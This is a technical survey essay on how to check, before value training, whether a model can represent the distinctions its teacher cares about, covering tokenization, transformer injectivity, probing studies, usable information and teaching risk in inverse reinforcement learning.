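# Finding out what distinctions a model can represent before training it on values

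## What it means for a model to miss a distinction

Developers train AI systems on values as well as skills. They want a chatbot to grant some requests and refuse others that look much the same, or a self-driving car to pass one vehicle and give way to another. Such training requires a model to behave differently in two situations, which it can do only if something inside it differs between them. Researchers in reward learning, robotics, computer vision and language modelling have worked on how to check this condition before this training starts.

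*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes a self-driving car that learns to drive in a simulator. The simulator covers ordinary driving but contains no ambulances or fire engines, and the car's description of its surroundings has no entry for them. When the car meets an ambulance on a real road, it should pull over, but it keeps driving because its description of the road is the same with or without the ambulance.

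More practice does not help, because the car's driving rule chooses an action based only on a description, so the same description always produces the same action (or the same odds, if the rule involves chance). The car should keep driving on the empty road and pull over beside the ambulance, but it gets the same description in both cases. However many times a trainer corrects the car beside the ambulance, each correction also teaches it to pull over on empty roads.

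The car is an example of a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the outputs improve by some measure. A feature is one property in the model's description of a situation, such as speed or distance to the kerb. In older systems an engineer lists the features, but a modern neural network builds its own by passing the input through a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The intermediate numbers for a given input are called activations, or hidden states, and together they make up the model's representation of that input.

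Reward is a number that scores how good an action or answer was. It comes from the teacher, which is whoever supplies demonstrations, labels or rewards. For large AI models, the teacher is the overseers who run the training, and the learner is the model. These models are usually pretrained on a huge and general body of data, then fine-tuned, which means trained further on a narrower set of examples or rewards. Training on values mostly happens during fine-tuning, when the model already has a representation. A difference between two situations is reward-relevant if it changes how good an action is by the teacher's standard. For a driver, the presence of an ambulance is reward-relevant, but the ambulance's number plate is not.

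Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue from cases like this in *Concept Alignment* that people and AI systems must share concepts before they can share values. In one example, a young child and an adult are dividing up juice. The child watches equal amounts go into a tall thin glass and a short wide one, but still believes the tall glass holds more. The two will disagree about whether the shares are fair even if both want them to be equal. The paper argues for its claim without testing it experimentally, and "before" may be too strong, since a learner might pick up a concept while learning a value that depends on it. The ambulance case supports a weaker claim that is hard to deny, which is that a learner can't learn to treat two situations differently if nothing in it differs between them.

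Rane and colleagues also mention an image classifier that learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf pictures. This failure differs from the car's because the pictures contained the animal as well as the snow, so the error arose after the classifier received its input.

The right repair depends on where a distinction goes missing. If the distinction never reaches the model, the model needs a new input, such as another sensor, a richer simulator or more context in the prompt. If it reaches the model but takes a lot of work to extract, the model needs representation learning, meaning training that builds activations in which the distinction is easier to read. If it is already easy to read but has no effect on behaviour, the model needs training that makes use of it. An overseer who mistakes one of these cases for another can put a lot of work into the wrong repair.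 All three are blind spots in a broad sense, though Ramakrishnan and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a simulator state in which the learned action is unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that map to it.

### Distinctions that never reach the model

A problem like the missing ambulance also occurs in language models. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Each token has an ID number, which the model uses to look up a list of numbers called the token's embedding. The rest of the network receives only these embeddings, not the letters themselves.

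A model cannot recover what its tokenizer discards. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of T5, an older language model whose tokenizer cannot represent curly braces. T5 is therefore poorly suited to the many programming languages that depend on them. Fine-tuning it on correct programs would not help it recognize braces.

Discarding a distinction can also be useful. In an experiment in the same paper, Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about a billion parameters, identical except for their tokenizers, and tested them on easy questions with altered text. When the questions used decorative Unicode letters, accuracy fell by an average of 53% relative to the plain version. The model with the tokenizer from XGLM, a multilingual system, lost only 11%, because that tokenizer converts decorative characters to plain ones before the model receives them. As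 a result, the model cannot represent the styling. That hardly matters for a question about the capital of France, but it could matter a lot in a mathematical text, where a bold x and a plain x may stand for different quantities. Whether the lost distinction is a blind spot therefore depends on the teacher's standard.

A model can also miss a distinction because its input lacks the relevant information. Suppose a nurse and a teenager type the same question about drug doses, word for word. The model receives the same tokens from both, so training can't teach it to tell them apart. The remedy is to state in the prompt who is asking.

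### Why text that arrives is almost never lost

A model might well merge two texts internally even when they arrive as different tokens. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks whose layers pass information between positions in the text, and some of their operations discard information when considered on their own. Normalization, for example, rescales a list of numbers so that many different lists give the same result.

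Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that whole prompts almost surely escape this fate. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Their theorem concerns decoder-only transformers, the usual kind, in which each position draws only on the text before it. The vocabulary is finite, the prompts have some maximum length, and the network's components are smooth in a strong sense. The initial parameters come from a random draw out of a continuous distribution, and training consists of any finite number of gradient descent steps (small adjustments of the parameters in the direction that reduces error) with step sizes between 0 and 1. Then, with probability one,

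r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ) for all prompts s ≠ s′,

where θ stands for the trained parameters and r for the final layer's activations at the last token of the prompt.

The proof fixes two different prompts and varies the model's parameters. Let h(θ) be the squared distance between the prompts' representations, so the prompts collide when h(θ) = 0. All the model's components are real-analytic, which roughly means that a power series describes them around every point, so h is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Finding one setting of the parameters that separates the two prompts rules out the first case. Nikolaou and colleagues construct such a setting. If the prompts first differ at some early token, they set an attention head, which moves information between positions, to fetch that token.

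A toy model with a single parameter θ might represent two prompts by the numbers θ and 2θ. The squared distance between them is h(θ) = θ², so the prompts collide only at θ = 0. A random draw from a continuous distribution has probability zero of being exactly 0. Because there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, the probability that any pair collides is also zero.

The argument so far covers a freshly initialized network, but training might still push the parameters onto a collision. The last part of the proof is therefore about how a gradient step changes a region of possible parameter values. Almost everywhere, the step is a smooth and locally reversible change of coordinates, so it can stretch or bend the region but cannot reduce its volume to zero.

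The team also searched for collisions in six existing models. They drew 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code and compared the last-token states in pairs, counting two states as a collision if they were within one millionth of each other. They found no collisions in about five billion comparisons. In Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. For two smaller models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, they took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and again found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

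Their algorithm, SipIt, recovers a prompt from the hidden states at every position in one layer. It works through the positions one at a time, trying candidate tokens until one reproduces the recorded state. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small without an error, in about 28 seconds per prompt.

*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the theorem to every layer and states that the result assumes exact real-number parameters and a finite set of prompts. Networks built on ReLU, a popular function with a sharp corner, fall slightly outside the formal argument, as do common training practices such as clipping and low-precision updates. In tests on LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, von Strauss found no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. Rounding activations to 4 bits produced a modest number of collisions, mostly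 in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues had found none after rounding weights to 4 bits, but rounding activations is harsher because it merges nearby values directly. Longer prompts also reduced the distance between the hardest pairs to separate, relative to the number of tokens that differed. The theorem does not settle the question for image and music transformers, and because it starts from tokens, it does not cover distinctions lost in tokenization, such as T5's missing braces.

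If the wording of the prompt differs between two situations, a language model's activations almost certainly differ too, so an overseer doesn't need to worry that the network has lost the distinction entirely.

The theorem that each prompt has a unique representation does not show that a model can use every distinction between prompts. It holds even for an untrained network with random weights, which cannot do anything useful. Some function could read off from that network's representation anything the prompt determines, such as whether a long number in it is prime, but the function might have to be an astronomically large lookup table. The network would not represent primality in a sense that helps a teacher. SipIt recovers the text by repeatedly running the model on candidate tokens, which the model's later layers cannot do while it is answering. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*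 (2026), which notes that GPT-2 meets the theorem's conditions, also places the difficulty in computing the input, even though only one input is correct.

### Distinctions that are hard to extract

The letters inside words are an example of information that is present but hard for a model to access. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) shows how GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". Adding a capital, a leading space or a punctuation mark produces different pieces, and the variants listed in the paper use 22 distinct tokens in total. Each token has a fixed spelling, but its ID number doesn't show the letters, so the model has to learn them from indirect evidence. Even the largest models once gave the wrong answer that "strawberry" contains two Rs.

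Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, tested how easily a token's letters can be read from its embedding in four models of about seven billion parameters. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property of the input from a model's activations, to name the letter at a given position in the token. A linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations, failed. A small neural network did better, naming the first letter correctly more than 80% of the time in three of the four models, but its accuracy dropped at each later position. Yet one of those three, LLaMA3-8B, could spell out whole tokens with 94% accuracy after seeing a few examples. Later layers rebuild the spelling in a form that is easier to read, with a sudden improvement a little before the halfway point in LLaMA3-8B.

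*Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) reports that linear probes could read a word's first, last and most frequent letters from the word's own tokens in all 16 models tested, which had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The probes outperformed predictors given only the word's length and its unordered set of letters, and about 70% of that advantage was already present in the embedding. Some of the disagreement with Hiraoka and Inui's results may come from the choice of words. Hiraoka and Inui used single tokens of at least five letters, while Acharya and colleagues used whole words, in which the last letter may be in a separate, short final token.

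Word length, by contrast, could not be predicted by the probes at the word itself any better than the word's set of letters already allowed. When the prompt asked for the length, the probes could predict it at the position where the answer was due. More generally, asking a question added a signal in the late layers, and that signal was stronger in larger models. How hard a distinction is to extract seems to vary within a single model, depending on the distinction, the layer, and whether the prompt asks for it.

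Rabe and colleagues tried to fix the problem by changing the representation. They added numbers computed from each token's characters to its embedding, and trained models from scratch on the same text as before. In their largest model, with roughly 800 million parameters, accuracy at counting letters rose from 12.6% to 27.4%, and accuracy at naming the letter in a given position rose from 10.3% to 16.2%. Accuracy at spelling words backwards stayed at zero. Each token already determined its spelling, so in one sense the new embeddings added no information. They made the spelling easier for the model to use, but it still failed most of the time.

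#### Usable information

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) define a measure of the information an observer can use with limited computation. Their motivating example is an intercepted message in code. Under Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure, the encrypted message carries as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, because unlimited computation could decrypt it. For anyone with a normal computer and no key, it carries practically none. They argue that what counts as information should depend on who is trying to use it.

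Let X be a representation and Y the distinction of interest. Choose a family V of permitted predictors, for instance all linear probes. A predictor f receives x and returns a probability for each possible value of Y, and its loss is −log₂ of the probability that it gave to the true value. Confident correct answers cost almost nothing and confident mistakes cost a lot. Then define

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average loss that any f in V can reach when it receives x,

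H_V(Y | ∅) = the lowest average loss that any f in V can reach when it receives nothing,

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

The last line is the usable information, or V-information. It measures how many bits lower the best permitted predictor's loss is with the representation as input than without it. Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, a value that predictors may approach without reaching. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. Xu and colleagues also require that every predictor in the family be able to ignore its input, which ensures that the result is never negative.

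The two measures can differ greatly, as an invented example shows. A bank's assistant may disclose an account's balance only to the account's owner. The bank has two customers, Ann and Bob, and the model represents each request with two numbers. The first is +1 if Ann is asking and −1 if Bob is. The second is +1 if the account is Ann's and −1 if it is Bob's. The four combinations of asker and account are equally common.

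| Asking | Account | Representation | Disclose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Ann | +1, +1 | yes |
| Ann | Bob | +1, −1 | no |
| Bob | Ann | −1, +1 | no |
| Bob | Bob | −1, −1 | yes |

Without input, a predictor does best by giving "yes" a probability of 50%, for a loss of 1 bit. An unrestricted predictor can apply the rule "yes if the two numbers are equal", which has a loss of zero. So the full information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

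Suppose V contains only linear probes, which convert a weighted sum of the two numbers into a probability. Weights of 1 and 1 give "yes" a probability of 88% when Ann asks about her own account, but 12% when Bob asks about his, and 50% in the two mixed cases. The average loss is (0.18 + 3.07 + 1 + 1) / 4, or about 1.31 bits, which is worse than the 1 bit lost by ignoring the representation. The best choice is zero for both weights, which means answering 50% every time and losing 1 bit. The usable information is therefore 1 − 1 = 0 bits, even though the representation fully determines whether the person has permission.

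Suppose a later layer multiplies the two numbers together. The product is +1 when asker and owner match and −1 when they do not, so a linear probe can recover the entire bit from it. Computation of this sort can never increase Shannon information (the data processing inequality), but it can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues regard this as a merit of the definition because it gives a reason for a network to have layers. When middle layers rebuild a token's spelling, they presumably increase usable information in the same way.

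The zero in the example depends on both the representation and the family of predictors. A small nonlinear network would extract the whole bit from the original two numbers. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) accordingly describes the measure as observer-relative. This makes the result of fine-tuning hard to predict, because it depends on what the rest of the model can extract after training has changed it, given the number of examples available. The family of predictors that training can reach is surely larger than the linear probes, and nobody can write it down exactly.

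### Distinctions that are extractable but unused

A model may not act on a distinction even when its activations hold a lot of usable information about it. In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) gave eight language models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters text descriptions of technical drawings, with the coordinates of lines and circles. They asked which of eight relations, such as parallel, tangent or concentric, held between two given elements. Linear probes on the activations scored between 0.68 and 0.73, where chance is 0.125 and a perfect score is 1. The models' own answers to the same questions scored between 0.03 and 0.34. Mistral-7B answered "Coincident" 99.8% of the time. Correcting for such favourite answers raised the top score only slightly, to 0.38.

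Liang and colleagues then fine-tuned three of the models on only 400 labelled pairs, and the scores of the models' own answers rose to between 0.64 and 0.70. One would hope for this result if the models already represented the distinction in their activations and needed only a little training to connect it to their output. They are careful about that reading, since fine-tuning can change the representation as well as the connection. Another reason for care is that probes on networks with random weights scored around 0.5, so a good part of what the probes found did not come from pretraining. But predictors given the raw coordinates and the same 400 examples scored no higher than 0.48, so pretraining had apparently made the relations easier to learn, even if fine-tuning also changed how the models represented them.

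Models that combine text with images show a similar gap. A vision encoder processes the picture and passes its activations to a language model. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) place the bottleneck in the language model's ability to interpret visual representations. They found that on six tasks that depend on looking closely, the combined systems often performed at chance, although probes at every layer recovered the answer about as well as probes on the vision encoder alone. Narrowing such a gap does not always require training. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu et al. (2026) raised accuracy across several families of these models by masking the input to highlight the regions that the deeper layers had already singled out as evidence.

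A distinction that a model represents can go unused because the model fails to state it, or because the model states it and then fails to act on it. *Structured but Silent* (2026) studies the first failure. Its probes on Llama 3.1 8B classified the capabilities that a query calls for, on three scales at once, with 94% accuracy, while the model's own classifications reached 68% when it was given four examples. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studies the second. It follows language models as they navigate a simple grid with walls, and describes three cases in which the model correctly reports that a direction is blocked and then chooses that direction anyway. Three cases in a toy world are not much evidence about how common this is, but they show that an agent can correctly answer "is the way blocked?" and still act against its answer. Rewarding correct answers to that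 question would train something the agent could already do.

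## How much a missing distinction can cost

Some blind spots do far more harm than others, so an overseer with time to look for only a few needs a way to tell which would do the most. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) proposes a measure called the teaching risk for a simple kind of learner. It is a number from 0 to 1 for how much of the true reward depends on features the learner cannot see.

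### Teaching risk

The learner acts in a world with finitely many states, such as the squares of a board. Each state s has k features, which form a list of numbers φ(s), and the reward in that state is a weighted sum of them:

R(s) = ⟨w*, φ(s)⟩ = w*₁φ₁(s) + … + w*ₖφₖ(s).

The weights w* describe what the teacher cares about. Haug and colleagues scale them so that their squares add up to 1, which gives w* a length of 1.

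A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. Its score is its average total reward, where a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, so the score depends only on the average discounted total of each feature. These totals form a list μ(π), and the score is ⟨w*, μ(π)⟩.

The teacher knows w* and sees φ(s). The learner sees only Aφ(s), where A is a matrix, a table of numbers that turns one list into another by taking weighted sums. A may drop some features or mix features together. The teacher demonstrates a policy, and the learner looks for a policy whose totals match the demonstration's in the features it sees. It can do this with standard algorithms from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour.

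In one respect this learner is better off than the car that missed the ambulance. Its policy can depend on the full state, so it can act differently in two states that have the same visible features. It just doesn't know which of its options the teacher would prefer. (The imitation gap, the loss when a learner copies a teacher who acts on information the learner lacks, is a separate problem.)

The kernel of A, written ker A, is the set of all changes in the features that the learner cannot see, meaning every v with Av = 0. The teaching risk is the length of the projection of w* onto the kernel:

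ρ(A; w*) = ‖projection of w* onto ker A‖ = the largest value of ⟨w*, v⟩ for any v in ker A of length at most 1.

A risk of 0 means that no invisible change affects the reward, and a risk of 1 means that the reward depends entirely on things the learner cannot see.

Suppose a delivery robot's reward is 0.6 times its progress plus 0.8 times the room it leaves for pedestrians, so w* = (0.6, 0.8), but the robot observes only its progress. Then A = (1 0), and the kernel contains every change of the form (0, y). The projection of w* onto the kernel is (0, 0.8), so the teaching risk is 0.8. The robot can't distinguish a policy with totals of (5, 5) from one with totals of (5, −5), but their rewards are 7 and −1. The gap of 8 is the teaching risk times the distance of 10 between the two totals.

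A learner can have a low risk without seeing every feature separately. If the robot saw only the sum of the two features, any change it missed would raise one and lower the other by the same amount. The effects on the reward would nearly cancel, and the risk would be about 0.14. If it saw only the combination 0.6 × progress + 0.8 × room, the risk would be zero, even though it could not tell the two features apart.

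### When the best demonstration is a poor lesson

Haug and colleagues illustrate the problem with a row of five cells. The agent starts in a random cell and must step left or right each turn. The cells' weights, from left to right, are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 before scaling, and the learner's only feature is whether the agent is in the middle cell. That cell's weight is 0, so all of w* lies in the kernel and the risk is 1.

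Scaling divides the weights by √2.5, so their squares become 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.4. If the teacher reveals the last cell, the squares for the hidden cells add up to 0.6, and the risk drops to √0.6, or about 0.77. Revealing the first cell as well lowers the risk to √0.2, or about 0.45.

The best policy moves right and then alternates between the last two cells, which earns 0.75 per step in the long run (in unscaled weights). Its mirror image moves left and alternates between the first two cells, which earns −0.75. Both policies visit the middle cell equally often, so a learner that can detect only the middle cell might adopt the worst policy after a perfect demonstration.

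The teacher could instead demonstrate a modest policy that goes to the middle and then alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right. This policy earns only 0.25 per step, but the only other deterministic policy that looks the same to the learner is its mirror image, which earns −0.25. The worst possible outcome therefore improves from −0.75 to −0.25. The modest lesson is better only in the worst case. If the learner were equally likely to adopt a policy or its mirror image, both lessons would earn an average of zero.

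A teacher can also do better than the optimal demonstration when the learner sees every relevant feature but has constraints of its own. In one example from *Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019), an agent on a grid earns 1.0 for collecting a star and 0.9 for a plus sign, and the optimal policy is to go to the nearest star and stay there. The learner's constraints limit its time near certain green cells, so it cannot copy this policy. It instead adopts the permitted policy whose feature totals are closest to those of the demonstration, which earns less than another permitted policy the teacher could have demonstrated. Tailoring the demonstration never hurts if the teacher knows the learner's constraints. A teacher who doesn't know them and gets no feedback can't generally do better than ignore them.

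### A bound on the loss

Real learners match a demonstration only approximately. Let π_T be the teacher's policy and π_L the learner's, and suppose their visible totals differ by less than ε, so that ‖A(μ(π_T) − μ(π_L))‖ < ε. Theorem 1 of Haug and colleagues then limits the difference between their true scores:

|⟨w*, μ(π_T) − μ(π_L)⟩| < ε/σ(A) + ρ(A; w*) · diam μ(Π).

Here diam μ(Π) is the greatest distance between the feature totals of any two policies. The number σ(A) is the smallest length that A gives to any visible change of length 1, meaning a change perpendicular to the kernel.

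The proof splits the difference μ(π_T) − μ(π_L) into a part inside the kernel and a part perpendicular to it. The learner sees only the perpendicular part. A maps this part to a vector shorter than ε, so its length must be less than ε/σ(A). Since w* has length 1, the perpendicular part can change the score by at most its own length. The part inside the kernel has length at most diam μ(Π), and each unit of that length changes the score by at most ρ. Adding the two bounds gives the theorem.

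If the delivery robot matches the demonstrated progress to within 0.1, and no two policies have totals more than 10 apart, its loss is below 0.1 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.1. Suppose an engineer then gives the robot a pedestrian sensor that registers only a hundredth of the true signal. The kernel now contains only zero, so the teaching risk falls from 0.8 to 0. But σ(A) is now 0.01, so a matching error of 0.1 allows a loss of up to 10, which is no guarantee in this example. A distinction that reaches the learner but is hard to extract therefore affects the first term of the bound, and an overseer who looked only at the teaching risk would miss the problem.

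Proposition 1 in the same paper is stronger. If the teaching risk is positive, then a truly optimal policy is suboptimal under every reward the learner could build from its visible features, except one that gives every state zero. The optimal totals lie on the boundary of the set of achievable totals, at a point where w* is perpendicular to the boundary. A positive risk means that some invisible change affects the reward, so a small invisible step leads from that point into the interior of the set. The learner can't tell the two points apart, so in its view the optimal totals are also in the interior, and some other policy always does better.

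This argument assumes, as Haug and colleagues state, that the boundary is smooth. In a finite world with more than one feature, the set of achievable totals has flat sides and sharp corners, and the same corner can be best for many rewards. The five-cell world is a counterexample once the teacher has revealed the last cell. The risk is still 0.77, but a learner that valued only the last cell would choose the right policy, so its actual loss would be zero. It would also copy a demonstration of that policy perfectly, because no other policy visits the last cell as often.

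Theorem 2 is a gentler version whose proof does not need the smooth boundary. It guarantees that for some reward built from visible features, the truly optimal policy falls short of the best by at most diam μ(Π) · ‖A‖ · ρ/√(1 − ρ²), where ‖A‖ is the most A can stretch any change. The last factor is about 0.1 when the risk is 0.1 and about 1.3 when the risk is 0.8.

### Choosing which feature to teach

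Since demonstrations alone can't guarantee a good result, Haug and colleagues also let the teacher add features to the learner's view. This could mean pointing out a quantity that a human learner had overlooked or installing a sensor on a robot. In the model, teaching a feature f adds a row to A. A teacher who could add any row could add w* itself and bring the risk to zero in one step, so Haug and colleagues restrict the teacher to a fixed list of teachable features.

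Haug and colleagues use a greedy algorithm, which makes the best choice available at each step without planning ahead. In each round the teacher compares the learner's score with the demonstrated policy's and stops if they are close enough. Otherwise the teacher works out how much risk would remain after teaching each feature on the list, and teaches the one that would leave the least. The learner adds this feature to its view and trains a new policy to match the demonstration. The teacher also stops after teaching a fixed number of features.

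Only the part of f that lies inside the kernel is new to the learner. If u is that part, scaled to length 1, then

new risk² = old risk² − ⟨w*, u⟩².

So a feature is worth teaching if the teacher cares about it and the learner cannot already observe it. Teaching a feature that repeats information the learner already has makes no difference, however important the feature is.

The experiments used gridworlds, which are square boards where an agent moves up, down, left or right. The first gridworld had 20 × 20 squares grouped into 2 × 2 blocks, with one feature for each of the 100 blocks and random reward weights. For every number of visible quantities from 1 to 100, the researchers drew five random matrices A and had a learner imitate the optimal policy. They scored the learner's policy from 0 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best).

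Scores varied less as the teaching risk fell, though many were high even when the risk was high. Learners with a discount factor of 0.9 did better at high risk than those with 0.5, presumably because a patient learner needs to identify only one good block, even a distant one, while an impatient learner needs to find reward nearby.

Random mixtures of the features reduce the risk slowly. If the matrix has no preferred direction, a learner given ℓ random mixtures of the 100 features misses about 1 − ℓ/100 of the squared length of w*. It needs about 75 mixtures to reduce the risk to 0.5, and 99 to reduce it to 0.1.

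A second experiment tested whether the greedy rule picks sensible features. The board had 25 blocks, a few of which carried large rewards or penalties, and the learner began with a random view of five numbers. In most of 100 runs, the rule first picked one of two high-reward blocks or one of two obstacles.

The last experiment compared the greedy rule with two alternatives in 100 random gridworlds, each with 70 teachable features. The greedy rule did significantly better than choosing features at random. The other alternative simulated a full round of learning for every candidate feature and chose the one that led to the highest score. It did slightly better than the greedy rule, but it took much longer to run and requires the teacher to know exactly how the learner learns, while the greedy rule needs only w* and the kernel of A. In Haug and colleagues' plots, the average risk stayed above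 0.5 even after 50 lessons, so the rule was useful even while the theorem guaranteed little.

### How far to trust the number

Haug and colleagues call their bound "overly conservative", and the five-cell world shows one reason. The bound covers the case where two policies' hidden totals differ in the most damaging direction and by the greatest possible distance, but the world may have no such pair of policies. The bound also doesn't account for which features tend to occur together. A learner that cannot see wolves but can see snow may do fine as long as wolves appear only in snow. The pessimism is useful if a wolf later appears on grass, because the bound covers that case too.

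The teaching risk also depends on the units of the features. If an engineer measures the room left for pedestrians in decimetres rather than metres, the numbers become ten times larger and the weight ten times smaller. After rescaling, w* is roughly (0.99, 0.13) and the teaching risk is 0.13 instead of 0.8, although the robot and its task haven't changed. The theorem still holds because the distances between totals grow to compensate, so a risk of 0.13 is reassuring only if those distances have been checked too.

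A more practical difficulty is that the teacher has to know both A and w*. Teachers often misjudge what a learner can perceive, and an overseer who could write down the weights of human values would need demonstrations much less.

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by using an expert's behaviour to estimate how much is missing from the recorded data. The paper focuses on medical records, which may omit something a doctor saw at the bedside. The method first fits a neural network reward model that explains the expert's actions as well as the recorded data allow. It then freezes this model and looks for the smallest extra rewards, different for each patient, that would make the remaining actions look close to optimal. Their average size is the estimate.

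In simple navigation tasks, the estimate was 1.2 or 1.1 when the expert's route depended on one hidden yes-or-no fact, and 2.7 when it depended on two. In a simulator of cancer treatment, it rose from 0.54 to 0.91 and then 1.65 as the researchers hid more of the patient's state. In real intensive-care records of treatment for low blood pressure, the estimate was 13.66 with only the time step visible. Adding variables only weakly related to the treatment reduced it slightly, to 13.56, while including all 14 clinical variables reduced it to 5.63. This fits the idea behind teaching risk that the importance of missing features depends on whether they affect decisions, not on how many there are.

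The method assumes that the expert acts nearly optimally, so a careless doctor would look like one with secret information. It shows how much information is missing and where in the data it matters, but not what it is. Benac and colleagues warn that the method may be hard to apply when states have many dimensions, so it is not ready for language models.

### Rewards that are not weighted sums

The bank assistant that may disclose a balance only to the account's owner does not fit the model, because its reward depends on whether two features match. Suppose one assistant discloses balances only to owners and another only to non-owners. Each makes half its disclosures to Ann and half to Bob, and half concern Ann's account and half Bob's. A learner that tracks who is asking separately from whose account it is could not tell the two assistants apart, although the first is always right and the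 second always wrong.

Klein, Weinberger and colleagues (2023), in *Active Third-Person Imitation Learning*, extended the theory to learners that watch a teacher from several perspectives, such as different camera angles. If the reward and every perspective are linear, Theorem 1 carries over almost unchanged, with all the matrices stacked into one. If the reward is nonlinear, they prove that in some cases the relative loss has no limit, even when the learner matches the teacher perfectly in each perspective and the perspectives together contain all the information. The same can happen with a linear reward if the perspectives distort the features nonlinearly, even reversibly. The bound may therefore not hold for a neural network, whose activations may preserve every distinction in a very distorted form.

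Klein and colleagues also describe a case in which the learner can still succeed. Each nonlinear piece of the reward may depend on several features, as long as the learner sees those features together in one perspective, through a reversible linear map. The learner must also match the probabilities of whole sequences of features, because matching averages is not enough. In the bank example, the learner would need to see the asker and the account together.

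Even with the right features, the learner needs a reward model that can express the rule. Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019) tested this in a small driving simulator in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The teacher's reward for using a lane reserved for cars with several occupants was +1, but −5 when police were present. The learner had features for both the lane and the police. It made no progress on this task when its reward model was a weighted sum of the features, but learned the task when the model included a squared term. One of the teachers always chose the demonstration on which the learner was furthest behind. When the learner had the weighted-sum model, this teacher kept demonstrating the police task, and the learner ended up worse overall than it did with random demonstrations.

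Kamalaruban and colleagues therefore use a more general condition. They call a learner ℓ-learnable if some setting of its parameters produces a policy whose score is within ℓ of the teacher's. This condition also applies to neural networks, but it lacks the attractive part of teaching risk, a simple formula for choosing which feature to add.

An agent that optimizes a reward can do far more damage with a missing feature than the imitating learners discussed so far, as *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows. In the paper's model, people care about several attributes of the world that compete for limited resources, and the agent's reward omits at least one of them. The paper gives conditions under which the agent eventually makes people worse off by an arbitrarily large amount. Its example is a recommender system that maximizes advertising revenue and engagement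 quality but ignores content diversity and community well-being. The total value to people rises at first, then falls as the system takes resources away from the attributes its reward omits.

The damage in that example comes from optimization in a world where the neglected attributes can fall very far. It does not come from nonlinearity, since the value is a plain sum. In the model of Haug and colleagues, the learner stops once it has matched the demonstration, and the totals can differ only by a fixed amount. Teaching risk may therefore badly understate the danger of a blind spot when a developer trains a model by reinforcement learning on an incomplete reward.

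Supplying the missing features would not remove the danger completely, because a learner can perceive everything that matters and still value it wrongly. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) address the criticism that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered only rewards that leave attributes out. They find conditions under which a reward can depend on every attribute and still lead to catastrophe when an agent optimizes it hard enough. Such rewards exist in theory, but that doesn't mean they are likely to arise in training.

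### What carries over to neural networks

Linear rewards are common in this field. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that theoretical work on aligning language models from existing data typically assumes a linear reward model over fixed, known features. The paper then studies networks that learn their own features. Some neural systems also use a linear reward by design. Behavioural foundation models, for example, learn features and many policies before they receive any task. Given a task, they approximate its reward with a weighted sum of the learned features and retrieve the matching policy.

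For these systems, Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, derive a bound with a familiar shape. If a weighted sum of the learned features can reproduce the reward exactly, the retrieved policy is optimal. Otherwise the loss is at most

‖ΔM‖₁ · ‖Δr‖∞,

where Δr is the error in the reconstructed reward and ΔM is the difference between how often the retrieved policy and the optimal policy visit each state. As in Theorem 1, one factor measures the part of the reward that the features fail to capture, and the other measures how differently the two policies behave. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) arrives at a bound with a similar reward-error term, which vanishes only if the reward is exactly linear in the features.

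Tu and colleagues then kept the features fixed and changed only how the system chooses the weights, so that high-reward states would rank clearly above low-reward ones. This improved performance on 42 of 45 simulated humanoid tasks and on 18 of 20 in another set of simulated control tasks. Part of the original loss must therefore have come from badly chosen weights. An overseer who saw only the poor scores might have looked for a missing feature when the existing ones could have supported a better policy.

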